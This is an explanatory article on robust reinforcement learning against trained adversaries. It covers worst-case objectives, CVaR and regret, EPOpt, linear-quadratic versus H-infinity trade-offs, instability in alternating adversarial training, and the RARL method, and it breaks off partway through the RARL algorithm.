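# Robust reinforcement learning with trained adversaries and the risk of over-conservative policies

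## What a robust policy is trained for and when it is too cautious

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the current state, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and a new state. For a walking robot, the state might be the angle and speed of every joint, the action a set of motor torques, and the reward the distance covered in the last fraction of a second. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

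Trial and error on real machines is slow and breaks them, so much of the training takes place in a simulator. No simulator gets friction, mass and motor delays exactly right, and the mismatch can make a policy fail. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained policies for a simulated one-legged hopper with a fixed torso mass and then changed the mass. Even slight changes made the hopper fall over when it tried to move forward.

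Robust reinforcement learning aims to produce policies that keep working when the environment differs from the one used in training. One family of methods trains a second agent, the adversary, which gains reward whenever the original agent, the protagonist, loses it. The adversary may push the robot, interfere with its motors, change the floor or corrupt its sensor readings. An adversary budget, such as a maximum force, limits the strength of these disturbances. The protagonist trains against the worst disturbances the adversary can find, in the hope that real conditions will be milder. They usually are, but the caution it has learned then lowers its performance. For example, a robot trained on ice may shuffle across dry concrete. A policy is over-conservative when the performance it loses in ordinary conditions outweighs the protection it gains against likely disturbances.

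### The worst case as an objective

The standard model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for each move, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. A robust Markov decision process keeps everything except the single $p$. In its place stands an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$, a collection of transition probabilities any of which might turn out to be the true one. A policy's worst-case performance is its lowest expected return over that set, and the minimax policy is the one whose worst-case performance is best:

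$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_{\pi,p}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big)$$

(With rewards the problem is strictly a max-min. The customary name, minimax, comes from game theory.)

Nobody can search all policies and all environments directly. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed how to break the problem into single steps. Ordinary value iteration keeps a table $V(s)$ of the return to expect from each state, and repeatedly replaces each entry with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. The robust version puts a minimum inside:

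$$V_{n+1}(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V_n(s')\big)$$

For each action, this robust Bellman update finds the transition probabilities in the set that give the action its lowest value. It then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. Iyengar proved that every sweep through the table multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the table converges to a single answer. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 sweeps bring the error below 1% of its starting size. The proof assumes that the adversary can choose $p$ independently for every state and action, a condition called rectangularity.

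The mathematics does not determine what belongs in the uncertainty set. Iyengar estimates the transition probabilities from observed counts and includes every distribution close enough to the estimate that the set contains the truth with some chosen confidence, say 95%. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* also derives a confidence region from past observations, then seeks the policy with the best worst-case performance over it. The shape of the set matters as well as its size. A simple alternative gives each probability its own interval, but Nilim and El Ghaoui warn in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that such intervals can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. Computing time is a lesser concern, since a robust sweep took a little under twice as long as an ordinary one in Iyengar's tests on problems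 with 500 states.

### The environment as an opponent

The minimum in the update can be treated as the choice of a second player, the adversary. This turns the robust Markov decision process into a zero-sum Markov game, a model that Littman (1994) brought from game theory into machine learning in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In such a game, two players act on a shared state, their joint actions determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Here the adversary's action is to select $p$ from the uncertainty set, and its reward is the negative of the protagonist's. Value iteration for this game converges to the robust value, as Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*.

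The fit is not perfect, because the order of play differs. Littman's players move simultaneously, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a good policy may have to randomize. In Littman's grid soccer experiments, for example, a defender can block any predictable attack indefinitely. Iyengar's adversary moves after seeing the protagonist's action, so the protagonist gains nothing by randomizing. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that it makes no difference which side commits first in their setting, but that result does not hold for every uncertainty set. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes cases where the order does matter and the protagonist could do better by abandoning the robust policy once the adversary had fixed its policy.

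*Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, 2005) trained the opponent instead of computing its move, and changed the opponent's role to pushing on the system being controlled. This "disturbing" agent was trained alongside a controlling agent that had to swing a pendulum upright. The paper drew on H-infinity control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers against the worst disturbance, for the observation that an error in a model looks just like a push. If the real pendulum is heavier than the simulated one, it departs from its predicted path as though something had shoved it. An agent that has learned to withstand shoves should therefore also cope with a wrong mass.

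In the conference version of their work, Morimoto and Doya trained a robust controller and an ordinary one to swing up a pendulum with a weight of 1 kilogram and a friction coefficient of 0.01. Both learned the task, but the robust controller needed more swings, a small, early example of robustness making a policy less efficient. With a weight of 3 kilograms and a friction coefficient of 0.3, only the robust controller got the pendulum up.

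A computer can solve the inner minimum exactly for a table of a few hundred states, but not for a robot with a dozen continuous state variables. For the robot, a neural network trained to reduce the protagonist's reward approximates the minimum, so what the protagonist learns depends on how good that approximation is.

### Three ways to cross a floor

Consider an invented example in which a robot has to cross a floor whose condition it cannot sense beforehand. Its simulator has a dry floor. In use, the floor is dry 90% of the time, wet 9% and icy 1%. The robot must choose one of three policies, without mixing them. The table gives each policy's return on each floor, followed by four ways of scoring the policy.

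| Policy | Dry (0.90) | Wet (0.09) | Icy (0.01) | Average | Worst case | Mean of worst 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk fast | 100 | 40 | −50 | 93.1 | −50 | 31 | 50 |
| Walk carefully | 80 | 70 | −10 | 78.2 | −10 | 62 | 20 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Nominal performance is the return in the undisturbed training environment, here the dry column. Average performance is the mean return over a stated distribution of environments, here the three floors at their true frequencies. Walking fast is best on both measures. Never moving is best on worst-case performance, since 0 is better than −10 or −50.

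Standing still is thus the minimax policy, though it is absurd by any ordinary standard. Compared with walking carefully, it gains 10 points on one floor in a hundred, or a tenth of a point on average, and loses 80 points on every dry floor and 70 on every wet one. The algorithm is working correctly, but the worst-case objective ignores how often each floor occurs, so a floor that turns up once in a hundred crossings counts as much as one that turns up ninety times. Littman noted in 1994 that judging a policy by the opponent that makes it look worst favours "conservative strategies" over daring ones.

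One remedy is to reconsider the uncertainty set. With ice removed, the worst cases become 40, 70 and 0, and walking carefully is the minimax policy. Removing that single entry changes the agent's decision from refusing to cross the floor to crossing it, so choosing what the adversary may do requires a judgement about the world. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a weak adversary may miss changes the agent will actually face, while one that is too strong makes the agent prepare for unrealistic scenarios and behave too cautiously.

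Another remedy keeps the ice but lets its rarity count. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. The worst 10% of crossings consists of the icy 1% and the wet 9%, so for walking carefully the figure is

$$\frac{0.01\times(-10)+0.09\times 70}{0.10}=62$$

against 31 for walking fast and 0 for standing still. CVaR is itself a worst case, with a weaker adversary. By an equivalence that Wang and colleagues restate, taking the worst 10% amounts to letting an adversary reweight the floors while forbidding it to multiply any probability by more than ten. It can make ice a 10% event, but it can't make ice certain. The fraction works as a dial for caution. In this example walking fast wins when the fraction is above 25.5%, walking carefully wins from there down to about 1.1%, and below that the robot stays put.

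Using regret changes the measure of performance rather than the weights. Regret is the gap between the best return achievable in an environment and the return the policy gets there. The best achievable returns on the three floors are 100, 70 and 0, so the regrets are 0, 30 and 50 for walking fast; 20, 0 and 10 for walking carefully; and 100, 70 and 0 for standing still. The minimax-regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is again walking carefully. Ice no longer determines the choice because no policy can get a return above 0 there, and regret counts only the shortfall from the best achievable return. Most robust methods for these problems had nevertheless concentrated on the plain worst case, as Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2013) noted in *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*.

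### Sampling environments and keeping the worst

Robust training does not require an adversary. Domain randomization draws a new environment at random from a chosen range for each stretch of training and maximizes the average return across the draws. Zouitine and colleagues note that the distribution is generally uniform. If the designer of the floor-crossing robot draws dry, wet and icy floors equally often, walking fast averages 30, walking carefully 46.7 and standing still 0, so training should end with the careful walk. At the true frequencies, the careful walk earns 14.9 points less per crossing than walking fast. A method that maximizes average return can therefore still be too cautious if it draws the floors at the wrong frequencies.

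EPOpt, the method that Rajeswaran and colleagues built for their hopper, sits between domain randomization and a true adversary. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Sample a batch of simulated robots from a distribution over physical parameters. For the hopper these were torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, and a batch held 240 robots.
2. Run the current policy once on each robot and record the return.
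3. Keep only the runs whose returns fall in the worst fraction, $\epsilon$, of the batch.
4. Update the policy on those runs alone.

With $\epsilon = 1$ the policy learns from every run, and the method is plain domain randomization. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ it learns from only the 24 worst runs of the 240, which approximates maximizing the CVaR of the worst tenth. The approximation is rough because each robot gets only one run, so a low return may reflect an unlucky start as much as a difficult body. The sorting in step 3 takes the place of an adversary, so there is no second agent to train.

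Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the finished policies on a grid of hoppers with different physical parameters. Among their results for the return were these:

| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hopper with the most likely parameters | 1710 | 352 | 414 |
| All sampled hoppers ($\epsilon = 1$) | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 |
| Worst 10% ($\epsilon = 0.1$) | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 |
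| Worst 5% ($\epsilon = 0.05$) | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 |

Over this range of bodies, training on many hoppers instead of one nearly doubled the mean and more than tripled the 10th percentile. Concentrating on the worst tenth lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile, a trade-off most designers of walking machines would accept. Narrowing further to the worst twentieth looks like a poor trade-off, because it lowered the mean by another 174 points and the 10th percentile by 215, while raising the 5th percentile by only 44.

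### Two causes of lost performance

A robust policy can score worse than an ordinary one in normal conditions for two reasons, which need different fixes. The worst-case objective may require lower performance in those conditions, so that even a perfect optimizer would accept it. Or training may have failed to find the minimax policy, and the protagonist is giving up performance needlessly.

In the floor example, a robot that stands still could be a case of either. If the uncertainty set includes ice, standing still is the minimax policy, and better optimization will not make the robot walk. Its designer has to shrink the set or change the objective. If the set leaves out ice, the minimax policy is to walk carefully, which guarantees 70. A robot that stands still then gets 0 on both the wet and the dry floor, so its caution gives it no protection. The objective is sound in this case, and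 the designer has to fix the learning instead. The robot may have fallen so often early in training that it stopped trying to walk and never discovered the careful gait.

Researchers can distinguish between the explanations by looking for a better policy. If another policy has higher nominal performance and a worst case at least as good, the objective did not require the loss. Failing to find such a policy doesn't show that the loss was necessary, since the search may not have been thorough enough. The comparison is less certain with a learned adversary, because the worst case is itself an estimate and a weak adversary makes a fragile policy look robust.

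Small problems avoid these difficulties because a computer can solve them exactly. In the technical report behind the 2005 paper, Iyengar generated random stopping problems, in which a decision maker must choose when to quit a fluctuating process and collect a reward. Iyengar solved each problem twice, once trusting the estimated probabilities and once guarding against the worst case in a 95% confidence region around them. When the estimates were right, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one. When the probabilities were the worst in the region, it earned more than two and a half times as much. Dynamic programming finds the optimum here, so the whole 15% loss comes from the robust objective. Iyengar, who called the experiments preliminary, suggested that the loss stayed small because the two policies differed in only a few critical states.

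Littman's soccer experiments compared policies that were learned rather than solved for exactly. Littman trained one player with a minimax rule and another with Q-learning, a standard method that ignores the opponent's choices. Both trained against an opponent that moved at random. Against that same opponent, each won about 99% of its games, but the minimax player was slower to score even though the opponent posed no threat. It finished 6,500 games in 100,000 steps, while the Q-learning player finished 11,300.

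Littman then estimated the worst case by freezing each player and training a new challenger to beat it. The ordinary player won no games, and the minimax player won 35%. A true minimax policy would have broken even because the game is symmetrical, so Littman concluded that a million steps of training had not been enough. The minimax player's slowness in front of goal may therefore be partly caution produced by the minimax objective and partly unfinished learning, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

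The same doubt applies to the last row of the EPOpt results. The decline at the 10th percentile could follow from the objective, which counts only the worst 5% of runs. It could also come from too little data, since each update at $\epsilon = 0.05$ uses only 12 of 240 runs. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that learning was unstable when they used small values of $\epsilon$ from the start. They suspected that penalizing bad runs so early kept the policy from exploring enough to find good ones. In these tests, they therefore used every run ($\epsilon = 1$) for the first 100 of the 200 rounds and then lowered $\epsilon$.

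Raising a trained adversary's budget can cause both kinds of loss at once. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) points out that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from completing its task. No policy does well in that case, so the objective is at fault. The paper also reports that very large forces bias the sample of situations from which the protagonist learns and make learning unstable, which is a fault of training. A falling return as the adversary grows stronger could come from either fault.

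## A linear control problem where the price of robustness can be calculated

Linear control problems, like the small stopping problems that Iyengar solved, have exact solutions, so it is easy to separate the performance lost by optimizing for the worst case from the effects of poor training. A short calculation gives the best controller for random noise, the best controller for the worst case and every compromise between them. The results of adversarial training can then be checked against these solutions.

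### Average cost and worst-case gain

Linear control describes a machine by a list of numbers $x_t$, such as an aircraft's speeds and angles, measured as deviations from steady flight. The state changes by the rule

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$$

The matrix $A$ determines how the current deviations affect the next state, $B$ determines how the control actions $u_t$ affect it, and $w_t$ is a disturbance such as a gust. Control engineers minimize a cost instead of maximizing a reward, so the protagonist tries to lower the total cost and the adversary tries to raise it. The cost of a step is $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$, which penalizes squared deviations and squared effort with weights set by $Q$ and $R$.

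Linear-quadratic control treats the disturbances as random noise with zero mean and minimizes the average cost per step. The best policy multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, $u_t=Kx_t$. Solving a single matrix equation, the Riccati equation, gives $K$.

H-infinity control makes no assumption about probabilities. The machine starts at rest, and the disturbance may be any sequence. The designer compares the total cost the disturbance causes with its energy, the sum of its squared values, and chooses the controller that minimizes the worst-case ratio of cost to energy. That ratio, the worst-case energy gain, is the square of the H-infinity norm, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in the survey *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*.

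As in Morimoto and Doya's pendulum task, an error in the model acts like a push on the system, so a small energy gain protects against model errors as well as pushes. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability as long as the energy the error adds is less than the cost divided by the worst-case energy gain. Halving that gain therefore doubles the error the controller can tolerate, measured in energy.

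Doyle showed in 1978 that a linear-quadratic controller working from noisy measurements can be extremely fragile to small changes in the system. H-infinity controllers are provably robust but tend to be overly conservative, according to *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which sets out to measure how much robustness reduces average performance.

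### Random noise plus a budgeted adversary

Lee and colleagues put both kinds of disturbance into one problem:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t+\delta_t$$

Here $w_t$ is random noise and $\delta_t$ is the adversary's push. The adversary sees the state, the control action and the current noise before it pushes, but not future noise. Its budget $\varepsilon$ limits the average of $\|\delta_t\|^2$ over time, so it can make a large push if it keeps others small. This becomes the ordinary linear-quadratic problem when the budget is zero, and the H-infinity problem when the noise is removed.

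The solution replaces the budget with a price. The adversary may push as hard as it likes but pays $\gamma^2$ for each unit of squared push, and the objective becomes the average of

$$x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t-\gamma^2\|\delta_t\|^2$$

A high price keeps the adversary weak. For a given price, the optimal controller follows from a modified Riccati equation, which splits into two parts:

$$P=Q+A^\top MA-A^\top MB(R+B^\top MB)^{-1}B^\top MA,\qquad M=P+P(\gamma^2I-P)^{-1}P$$

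The matrix $P$ measures the future cost of being in a given state. In the ordinary Riccati equation $P$ also stands where $M$ stands here. $M$ is larger than $P$, so the controller behaves as though future deviations were more expensive than they are. Its feedback is $K=-(R+B^\top MB)^{-1}B^\top MA$, and the adversary's best reply is also an explicit formula:

$$\delta_t=(\gamma^2I-P)^{-1}P\big((A+BK)x_t+w_t\big)$$

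The term in brackets is where the state would go without a push, so the adversary amplifies the existing motion. The formulas hold only while $P$ is smaller than $\gamma^2I$. If $\gamma^2$ is too small to meet this condition, the adversary can always gain more from a larger push than it loses to the added penalty, and no controller can keep the objective finite.

To find the penalty on the adversary's pushes that matches a budget of $\varepsilon$, Lee and colleagues solve the equations for a trial penalty and calculate the adversary's average squared push. They lower the penalty if this average is below $\varepsilon$, raise it if the average is above, and repeat until the two match. The robust controller therefore depends on the noise level, whereas the ordinary one does not. For a fixed budget, stronger noise makes the adversary relatively less important and moves the best controller back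 towards the ordinary one.

### A system with one state variable

With $A=B=Q=R=1$ and noise of variance 1, the problem needs only school algebra. The state $x$ is a single number, such as a cart's distance from its mark. Without control, the cart stays where the last disturbance left it. The penalty at each step is $x^2+u^2$, where $u$ is the control input.

Suppose that the future cost of a deviation $x$ is $Px^2$, plus a constant. Let $\phi=x+u+w$ be the next position without a push. The adversary chooses $\delta$ to maximize $P(\phi+\delta)^2-\gamma^2\delta^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\delta=P\phi/(\gamma^2-P)$, and substituting this back gives $M\phi^2$ with

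$$M=\frac{\gamma^2P}{\gamma^2-P}$$

The controller then minimizes $u^2+M(x+u)^2$. The noise adds only a constant, because its mean is zero. The result is

$$K=-\frac{M}{1+M},\qquad P=1+\frac{M}{1+M}$$

Eliminating $P$ and $M$ leaves $K^2-K=\gamma^2/(\gamma^2-1)$, whose negative root is the feedback.

Two formulas then give the average cost and the worst-case energy gain for any feedback $K$ between 0 and −1. Under noise alone, the variance of the position settles at $1/(1-(1+K)^2)$, so the average cost is $(1+K^2)/(1-(1+K)^2)$. The disturbance that does the most damage for its energy is a steady push in one direction. A push of 1 per step moves the cart until the correction balances it, at a distance of $1/|K|$. The cost per step is then $(1+K^2)/K^2$, which is the worst-case energy gain.

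| Price $\gamma^2$ | Matching budget $\varepsilon$ | Feedback $K$ | Average cost | Worst-case energy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0 | −0.618 | 1.618 | 3.618 |
| 5 | 0.34 | −0.725 | 1.650 | 2.904 |
| 3 | 3.0 | −0.823 | 1.731 | 2.477 |
| 2 (limit) | unlimited | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The first 20% cut in the worst-case gain raises the average cost by 2%. The full cut of 45% raises it by 24%. Most of that increase comes in the last step, when the price falls from 3 to its limit of 2.

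The controller in the last row sets $u=-x$, which cancels the entire deviation at every step, so disturbances never accumulate. The ordinary controller removes only 62% of the deviation at each step. This saves effort when the disturbances are random, because the next one is as likely to push the cart back as to push it farther away. Under a steady push, the uncorrected deviation accumulates.

Early robustness is cheap because the ordinary controller already has the lowest possible average cost, and a curve is flat at its minimum. For any feedback, the loss compared with the ordinary controller is

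$$\frac{2.618\,(K+0.618)^2}{1-(1+K)^2}$$

Small changes in $K$ therefore reduce performance very little, but they start lowering the worst-case gain immediately. Raising the penalty on the adversary from 5 to 10 weakens it and reduces the loss from 2% to 0.4%.

This small system also makes it possible to say precisely when a controller is over-conservative. Suppose an adversary has a budget of 0.34, about a third of the noise's average squared size, and uses whichever attack raises each controller's cost the most. The ordinary controller, which makes no preparation for an adversary, then has a cost of 4.44 per step, and the controller designed for this budget has a cost of 4.32. The robust design has the lower average cost overall if the adversary is present in more than about a fifth of runs. The limiting controller, which is the right choice against an unlimited adversary, is over-conservative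 here. Its cost under this attack is 4.99, which is 12% higher than the ordinary controller's, and its cost in calm conditions is 24% higher.

Because the equations give the exact optimum, all of these losses come from the objective.

### Why robustness costs more in some systems

Robustness raises the average cost more when the controls have less effect on the state. If the cart's motor is half as strong ($B=0.5$), the ordinary controller has an average cost of 2.56 and a worst-case gain of 10.56. Cutting that gain by 45% raises the average cost by 33%, compared with 24% for the stronger motor. The smallest achievable gain is 5, and reaching it raises the average cost by 95%. The limiting controller still cancels the whole deviation at each step, but with the weaker motor this takes twice as much control input.

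In larger systems, engineers use the controllability Gramian, a matrix that adds up the effects of $B$, $AB$, $A^2B$ and so on, to measure how far the controls can move the state. Its smallest singular value, $\nu$, corresponds to the direction in which the state is hardest to move. Lee and colleagues prove that the increase in average cost is at most of order $\sigma_w^2/(\gamma^4\nu)$, where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the noise. The harder it is to move the state in that direction, the smaller $\nu$ is and the larger this bound becomes.

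The performance lost to robustness also has a proven lower bound, of order $\sigma_w^2\eta^2/\gamma^4$. Here $\eta$ is the largest singular value of a second Gramian, which measures how far disturbances can move the system while the ordinary controller is running. The minimum loss is therefore larger for systems that disturbances move easily. Both bounds apply when $\gamma$ is large enough, and both shrink with the fourth power of $\gamma$, which is consistent with the small losses from the first steps toward robustness in the table.

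The bounds are more useful for ranking systems than for predicting a loss. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the same group checked similar bounds for estimating a single hidden number from noisy measurements. The lower bound followed the true loss closely, but the upper bound was too high by several orders of magnitude. The control bounds also assume an adversary that is penalized for its disturbances. The group only conjectures that the loss depends on the system in a similar way when the adversary has a fixed budget instead.

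Their simulations support the conjecture. One simulated system has a position and a speed. The controls act only on the speed, and a parameter sets how strongly speed changes position in each step. When this parameter is small, the controls can hardly correct the position, and the ordinary and robust controllers differ widely in cost. In the 2022 experiments, the gap narrowed steadily as the parameter rose from 0.3 to 1.2.

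Poor sensing has a similar effect. In the 2023 paper, a controller balances a pole using a camera to track a point on it. The lower the point, the less information the image contains about the pole's motion, and the more average performance the controller gives up for robustness. Weak controls and poor sensing together make the trade-off even worse.

Lee and colleagues compared four controllers on a linear model of a Boeing 747: the ordinary one, an H-infinity one, an established hybrid of the two, and their own with a moderate budget of 0.5. Under pure noise, the ordinary controller did best and theirs came close. Theirs did best under noise whose mean drifted slowly up and down, and also against the adversary it was designed to resist. The drifting noise is the more informative test because neither pure randomness nor a deliberate attack describes it well. It resembles the steady push that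 hurt the ordinary cart controller.

### How alternating training can fail

Adversarial training may not find a good compromise even when one exists. Pinto and colleagues' method, designed for simulated robots, trains the adversary for a while against a fixed protagonist, then the protagonist against a fixed adversary, and repeats. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) applied this method to linear-quadratic problems. They used exact gradients, the directions of steepest improvement, so that sampling errors could not cause any failure.

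One of their examples has a single state variable:

$$x_{t+1}=2.7x_t-0.45u_t-0.15w_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the adversary's action. Each step incurs a loss of $x_t^2+u_t^2$, and the adversary incurs a penalty of 2.0736 per unit of $w_t^2$. Without control, the deviation grows 2.7-fold at every step. The protagonist sets $u_t=kx_t$, and any $k$ between about 3.8 and 8.2 stabilizes the system when the adversary does nothing. The game has an equilibrium at $k=5.50$, where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy.

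Zhang and colleagues first started at $k=4.6$, where the system is stable without disturbance and the deviation shrinks to 63% of its size at each step. When they trained the adversary with $k$ held fixed, it drove the system unstable even with tiny training steps. The worst-case energy gain at this $k$ is 3.64, meaning that the adversary can cause 3.64 units of cost for each unit of squared disturbance, while its penalty is only 2.07. It can therefore increase its objective without limit by using larger disturbances, so there is no best policy for training to find.

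A starting policy must therefore meet a stricter requirement than stability. Its worst-case energy gain must be below the penalty on the adversary, a condition the paper calls robust stability. In this example, the condition holds for $k$ between about 4.95 and 6.66, well under half of the stabilizing range.

Training first without an adversary would provide such a start here, because the ordinary optimum is $k=5.20$, but it does not always do so. The ordinary cart controller, for example, has a worst-case gain of 3.618, so it fails the condition at a price of 3, even though a good robust controller exists at that price.

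Training can still fail from a suitable starting point. In a second run, Zhang and colleagues began at $k=6.6$, inside the safe range, and allowed each player 100 updates per turn. The adversary converged to its best reply, $w_t=2.56x_t$. They then froze that policy and trained the protagonist, which moved straight into the unstable region. The objective penalised the frozen adversary by about 13.6 units for each unit of $x_t^2$, and this penalty was subtracted from the score the protagonist was minimising. Once $k$ falls below about 3.5, the penalty outweighs the terms that raise the score, so the protagonist can lower its score indefinitely by letting the state grow without limit. It was exploiting a fixed opponent, and its policy became less robust as its score improved.

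Both failures are failures of training, not cases of excessive caution. The problem has a minimax policy that is easy to compute.

### Restoring convergence with a double loop

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to change how often each player learns. An inner loop trains the adversary until it has found its best reply to the current protagonist. An outer loop then changes the protagonist by one small step, and the adversary trains again before the next step so that the protagonist never has time to exploit an outdated opponent.

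They prove that if the first policy satisfies the robust stability condition and the steps are small enough, every later policy satisfies it too. The protagonist converges to the equilibrium, so in this setting the double loop finds the minimax policy. The guaranteed convergence is slow, with an error bound that shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of outer steps, although convergence can speed up near the solution. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper (2020) considered the slow guarantee a weakness, and another noted that systems with linear behaviour everywhere are rare in practice.

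Less careful schemes often also worked. In the experiments, alternating single updates and updating both players at once both converged from a robustly stable start. Some schemes with several adversary updates per turn failed from an equally good start. The paper gives no general rule for predicting which of these shortcuts will work.

The protagonist in effect needed some robustness before adversarial training could add more, but a policy that lacked it could be adjusted first. Zhang and colleagues took the failed policy at $k=4.6$ and lowered its H-infinity norm, using small trial changes to the policy to estimate the slope. Once the policy met the condition, they added the adversary, and even alternating single updates then reached the equilibrium quickly.

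The double loop does not require knowing $A$ and $B$. Keivan, Havens and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used a version that learns from simulator runs. They built it into a larger procedure for designing controllers that must withstand several separate sources of model error.

### What does not carry over to neural networks

The linear game avoids several difficulties that arise when both players are neural networks. The protagonist and the adversary each learn only a matrix. Under standard conditions, any pair of stable policies at which both gradients vanish is an equilibrium, so training cannot get stuck at a stable pair that is not one. The inner loop provably finds the strongest adversary, whereas training a neural-network adversary may stop at a weak attack.

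The condition on the starting policy is also harder to check for nonlinear systems. For a linear system, a computer can calculate the H-infinity norm directly. Nonlinear systems are often stable only near a particular operating point, and Hu and colleagues note that it is unclear how to describe the set of acceptable policies. They add that the theory of these methods for deep reinforcement learning from camera images is largely unknown. Even a linear system becomes harder when the controller cannot see the whole state. In 2023, Lee and colleagues gave equations for the robust controller in that case, but they knew of no numerical method that provably solves them and used one that works well in practice.

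Later work extends parts of the theory. *Reinforcement Learning Method for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in Infinite Horizons* (2026) proves that a learning method converges in continuous time with random noise, still with linear dynamics. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves convergence for alternating updates in a driving problem, but only for an idealized game with extra terms that smooth both players' choices. For a quadrotor, *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) derives both players' gradients for general costs and policies, then alternates single updates. In the linear experiments, this kind of scheme worked from a good starting point but had no guarantee.

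The imbalance between the players may be worse outside the linear case. Zhai, Luo and colleagues argue in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) that a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy when the system is hard to stabilize. An adversary that becomes too strong for the protagonist can destabilize the system and leave the protagonist less robust than before. In a simulator that caps the adversary's force and ends a run when the robot falls, the cost cannot grow without limit as it does in the linear game, so the same failure would appear as short runs and low returns.

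## Simulated robots pushed by a learned adversary

Pinto and colleagues trained one neural network to control simulated running and hopping robots and a second one to push them. Their method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), extended Morimoto and Doya's pendulum experiments, and much of the later work in deep reinforcement learning builds on it or uses it as a baseline. The earlier linear games penalized the adversary for every push, whereas RARL has no such penalty but limits the adversary's force.

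### Modeling errors as forces

A walking policy trained on carpet may later have to cross ice. EPOpt would prepare for this by training on many values of friction, mass and other parameters. Pinto and colleagues argue that nobody can list every way a simulator might differ from reality. Like Morimoto and Doya, they treat all such differences as extra forces and expect a policy that withstands every push to withstand the differences too.

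Newton's second law shows why this can work. Suppose a body has mass $m$ in the simulator but $m+\Delta$ in reality. If the motors lift it with force $f$ and gravity is $g$, its real upward acceleration $a$ satisfies

$$(m+\Delta)a=f-(m+\Delta)g$$

Moving the error to one side gives

$$ma=f-mg-\Delta(a+g)$$

The real body therefore moves exactly as the simulated one would under an extra downward force of $\Delta(a+g)$. If the real body is at rest and half a kilogram heavier than the simulated one, that force is 4.9 newtons. Errors in friction have a similar effect. When a foot presses on the ground with 50 newtons, lowering the friction coefficient by 0.1 reduces the available grip by 5 newtons, which is much like pushing the foot sideways with 5 newtons.

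### Where the adversary pushes

The five test tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The protagonist has to keep a pole upright in the first task and move forward in the other four.

| Task | Body | Adversary's forces |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Pole on a sliding cart | 2 components at the center of the pole |
| HalfCheetah | Two-legged runner with 6 motorized joints | 2 components each on the torso and both feet |
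| Swimmer | Three links and 2 joints in a thick fluid | 3 components at the center of the body |
| Hopper | One leg with 3 joints | 2 components on the foot |
| Walker2D | Two-legged walker with 6 joints | 2 components on each foot |

Pinto and colleagues suggest using knowledge of each robot to aim the adversary at the robot's weak points. They add that in a simulator the adversary can also have abilities the protagonist lacks, such as suddenly changing the friction, though in these experiments it only pushes the robot.

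At every step, both agents observe the state and act, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. The adversary therefore earns reward for anything that slows the hopper or knocks it over, so nobody has to define which pushes are harmful.

The learned attacks make physical sense. When the cart is still and the pole leans, the adversary pushes the pole further the same way, much as the optimal adversary in the linear problem amplifies existing motion. When the cart is moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushes the pole forward. The cart then has to speed up to stay underneath and may run out of track. A backward push would do less damage, since the cart could respond by slowing down. While the hopper is in the air, the adversary pushes horizontally to hold it back. Once the hopper's foot is on the ground, the adversary pushes upward, which reduces the foot's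 grip.

### The alternating algorithm

RARL trains the two networks in turn:

1. Set the parameters of the protagonist's policy $\mu$ and the adversary's policy $\nu$ at random.
2. Freeze $\nu$. Run both policies together for a batch of runs, and record the states, both agents' actions and both agents' rewards.
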